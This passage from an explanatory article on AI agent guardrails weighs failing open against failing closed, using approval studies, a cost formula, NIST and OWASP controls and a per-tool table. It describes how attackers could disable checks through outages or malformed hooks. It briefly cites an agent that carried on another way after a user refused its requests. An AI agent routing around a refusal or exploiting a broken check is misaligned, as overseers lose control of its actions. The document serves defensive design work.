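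Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Paid testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But Anthropic has an interest in this result because the company offers an automatic reviewer as the alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found somewhat more caution. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Those who had first written their own permission policy approved 66.8%, but they saw only the actions their policy referred to them, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

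Experience may also make people less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agent-written code approved 27.9% of submissions at first and 42.4% by the end, while their requests for changes fell by half. Better code could explain part of the increase. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines instead of trust. One interviewee had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued another way.

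Other users switch the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A guardrail that prompts users too often can therefore protect them less than one that rarely does.

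### A break-even point

Suppose that refusing a harmless call costs *c*, that letting a harmful one run costs *h*, and that a share *p* of the calls without a verdict are harmful. Failing open costs less on average if *ph* < (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If refusing a legitimate refund costs the shop 5 dollars of staff time and granting a wrongful one costs 450 dollars, failing closed costs less on average once more than 5/455 of requests, or about 1.1%, are wrongful. For deleting a temporary file that takes 1 dollar of work to recreate, with a refusal still costing 5 dollars, that threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

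For accidental failures, *p* may be close to the share of harmful calls in ordinary traffic, which is tiny, so failing open is better even for the refund. But when an attacker causes the failure, *p* is close to 1, and no threshold below 1 justifies failing open. Failing open is therefore defensible where an attacker can't cause the failure or would gain little by causing it.

### Where failing open holds up

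A monitor that only records what an agent does blocks nothing, so if it refused calls when it broke, it would interfere more while broken than while working. Shaw cites a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which says that observation-only hooks should generally fail open. Failing open can still give an attacker a gap in the record. Oathpost's client reduces this problem by writing a marker to disk before any unchecked call runs, and a sudden run of markers should alert someone.

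The same reasoning applies to a trial period before enforcement. Denials have no effect yet, so breaking the check doesn't help an attacker carry out the action. The trial's recorded denials also show what the policy would refuse, and its gap markers show what failing closed would refuse. The danger is that when the trial ends, an operator may switch the role to enforcing but forget to change the separate failure setting.

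The case for failing open is weaker for low-stakes, reversible actions. Claude Code lets most edits inside the project run without a verdict from its model judge, partly because developers can review them and restore the old version. But an attacker would choose to edit a file that another program runs before anyone looks at it. An edit is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time and nothing acts on it first. A limit on the number of unchecked actions also matters, because deleting 10,000 drafts would be a disaster even though deleting one is only a nuisance.

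Blocking an action can itself cause harm. Electric locks on escape routes usually release when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is worse than letting in a burglar. Similarly, when a shop's agent tries to freeze customer accounts after a password theft, each blocked freeze gives the thief more time. But if the guardrail fails open, an attacker who can disable the check could also trick the agent into freezing every account. The shop could instead keep a small emergency rule next to the enforcement point that allows up to ten freezes an hour, each of which staff can reverse. This rule can allow or refuse each freeze even when the policy server is down, so the guardrail doesn't have to fail open.

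Failing open is also less risky for a model judge that only adds to deterministic rules. The rules still apply when the judge fails, so an attacker who exploits the failure can do at most what the rules allow.

### Why vendors ship the open setting

Oathpost fails open by default even for roles that enforce a policy, although its documentation recommends the closed setting for them. Shaw doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that a single default has to serve both observing and enforcing roles, and new customers usually start by observing, where the open setting is right. A vendor could avoid the problem by making the default open for roles that observe and closed for roles that enforce.

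Commercial incentives also favor failing open. A customer notices at once when a guardrail blocks legitimate work, and blames the guardrail, but may never find out that it let a harmful call through during a fault. The AIRS hooks allow everything on every error path, and *Design Decisions* calls it "unacceptable" to block a developer's workflow because of infrastructure problems. One of those error paths is a circuit breaker, which is code that stops contacting a service for a while after repeated failures. If an attacker can cause those failures, the traffic that follows also goes unscanned.

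Cursor likewise documents that an action proceeds when a hook fails, and users can change this for each hook. The default is sensible for a hook that formats code after an edit, but a reply in the Cursor forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook* calls it "the wrong default" for security hooks.

The default matters most when no one is supervising the agent. According to GitHub's *hooks reference*, Copilot's cloud agent has all tool permissions in advance and shows no permission dialogs. If one hook in a configuration file is malformed, the system logs the problem, skips that hook and loads the others. A typo in a guardrail's entry could therefore remove the guardrail without stopping the agent.

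### Between open and closed

A team can choose the failure setting for each role or class of tools. In Oathpost, a role can make its organization's default stricter but never looser. Shaw also describes Tracekit, a system for auditing agents that blocks some classes of tools during an outage of its signing service and lets others run, then produces a signed record of the gap. Tools have to be classed by their effects, not their names. If the refund tool fails closed but the shell fails open, refunds effectively fail open for any agent that can reach the payment service through the shell.

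Asking a person works well on paper. Ameur and colleagues tested 30 attacks and 30 harmless requests in which IntentFlow had to match a server address to the user's request:

| If the address remains unresolved | Attacks that ran | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 14 |
| Let it run | 5 | 14 |
| Ask the user | 0 | 28 |

Failing open let through five attacks and completed no additional harmless work. The last row assumes a user who always answers correctly, which is very optimistic given the approval rates above. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that its approval designs needed only 0.75 prompts per harmless task on AgentDojo, again with simulated approvers. The paper also simulates tired users and sensibly concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

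Read-only operation keeps part of the service running during an outage, and LeanGuard's results suggest that how much depends on the domain. Telecom agents did just as well without the ability to make changes, but success on harmless travel, finance and legal tasks fell to zero. An agent can still send out what it has read, so a read-only mode should also block outgoing messages and unapproved network requests.

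Holding an action suits work that can wait a few minutes. The harness stores the exact request and retries the check. If the decision point has not recovered by a deadline, the harness refers the request to a person. Most of the restarts in Shaw's tests would then have caused a short delay instead of a refusal. The harness has to recheck each request when releasing it, since the facts may have changed. It should also limit how many requests each agent can have waiting.

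For urgent cases, a team can provide an emergency override. An authenticated member of staff, never the agent, approves one named action for a short time. The system records the override before the action runs, using the local disk if the usual database is down, and notifies a second person. An attacker may cause an outage to get staff to use the override, so it should permit only the named action, such as a particular refund, and leave the check in force for everything else.

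### Four tools and one outage

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Adding the attacker's gain from breaking the check leads to the following settings for the shop's agents when no verdict arrives:

| Tool | Can someone undo it? | Setting when no verdict arrives | What an attacker gains by breaking the check |
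|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing changes, but the model can't unread a secret | Run if the file is on a fixed list of ordinary files, otherwise refuse | Ordinary text in the model's context |
| Run a shell command | It depends on the command | Refuse, or run it in a disposable copy without network access | A delay, or changes that the harness discards |
| Send an email | No | Hold and retry, then ask a person | A late email, unless the person approves a bad one |
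| Issue a refund | Only if the customer returns the money | Hold, then repeat every check, with a staff override for urgent cases | A late refund, unless staff misuse the override |

Only the first row lets the agent act on real data without a fresh verdict, and there a fixed local list replaces the missing verdict. The agent must not be able to change that list. Allowing reads is also harder to defend if the folder contains customer records or if the agent can still send email during the outage.

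Under the shell row, a coding agent's users would lose most of its value during an outage. Letting the agent work in a disposable copy preserves much of that value, because it can still edit and test code while the harness holds back the results. Commands that need the network, such as installing a new package, would have to wait.

### What NIST and OWASP ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Control AC-25 specifies a reference monitor in nearly the same words as Anderson's three requirements. Under SC-24, a system must fail to a known state defined by the organization while preserving information about its state. SI-17 specifies fail-safe procedures, such as alerting an operator or shutting down a process, for listed failures.

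SC-24 and SI-17 let the organization choose the failure state and procedure, so neither literally requires an agent guardrail to fail closed. They do require the organization to choose beforehand and write the choice down, which rules out an accidental default in an error handler. A related control, SC-7(18), is stricter and requires that the system not enter an insecure state when a boundary device, such as a firewall, fails. A gateway between an agent and its tools arguably counts as a boundary device. NIST's standard set of controls for high-impact systems includes SC-24 and SC-7(18), but none of its standard sets includes AC-25 or SI-17.

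OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends complete mediation by name in its entry on excessive agency. It tells developers to put authorization in the systems that the tools call, as the shop does with its gate at the payment service, instead of letting a model decide what it may do. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) recommends an enforcement point that checks a tool call's intent and arguments before the call runs.

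OWASP's general list for web applications deals more directly with errors. Its entry on exceptional conditions advises developers to roll back the whole transaction if something fails partway through, which it calls failing closed. For an agent, that advice covers faults that occur after the guardrail's verdict as well as cases where the verdict is missing. If the shop's refund involves a ledger entry and a payment, and the payment fails, the harness should reverse the ledger entry. A sent email can't be reversed, so the harness should send it last.
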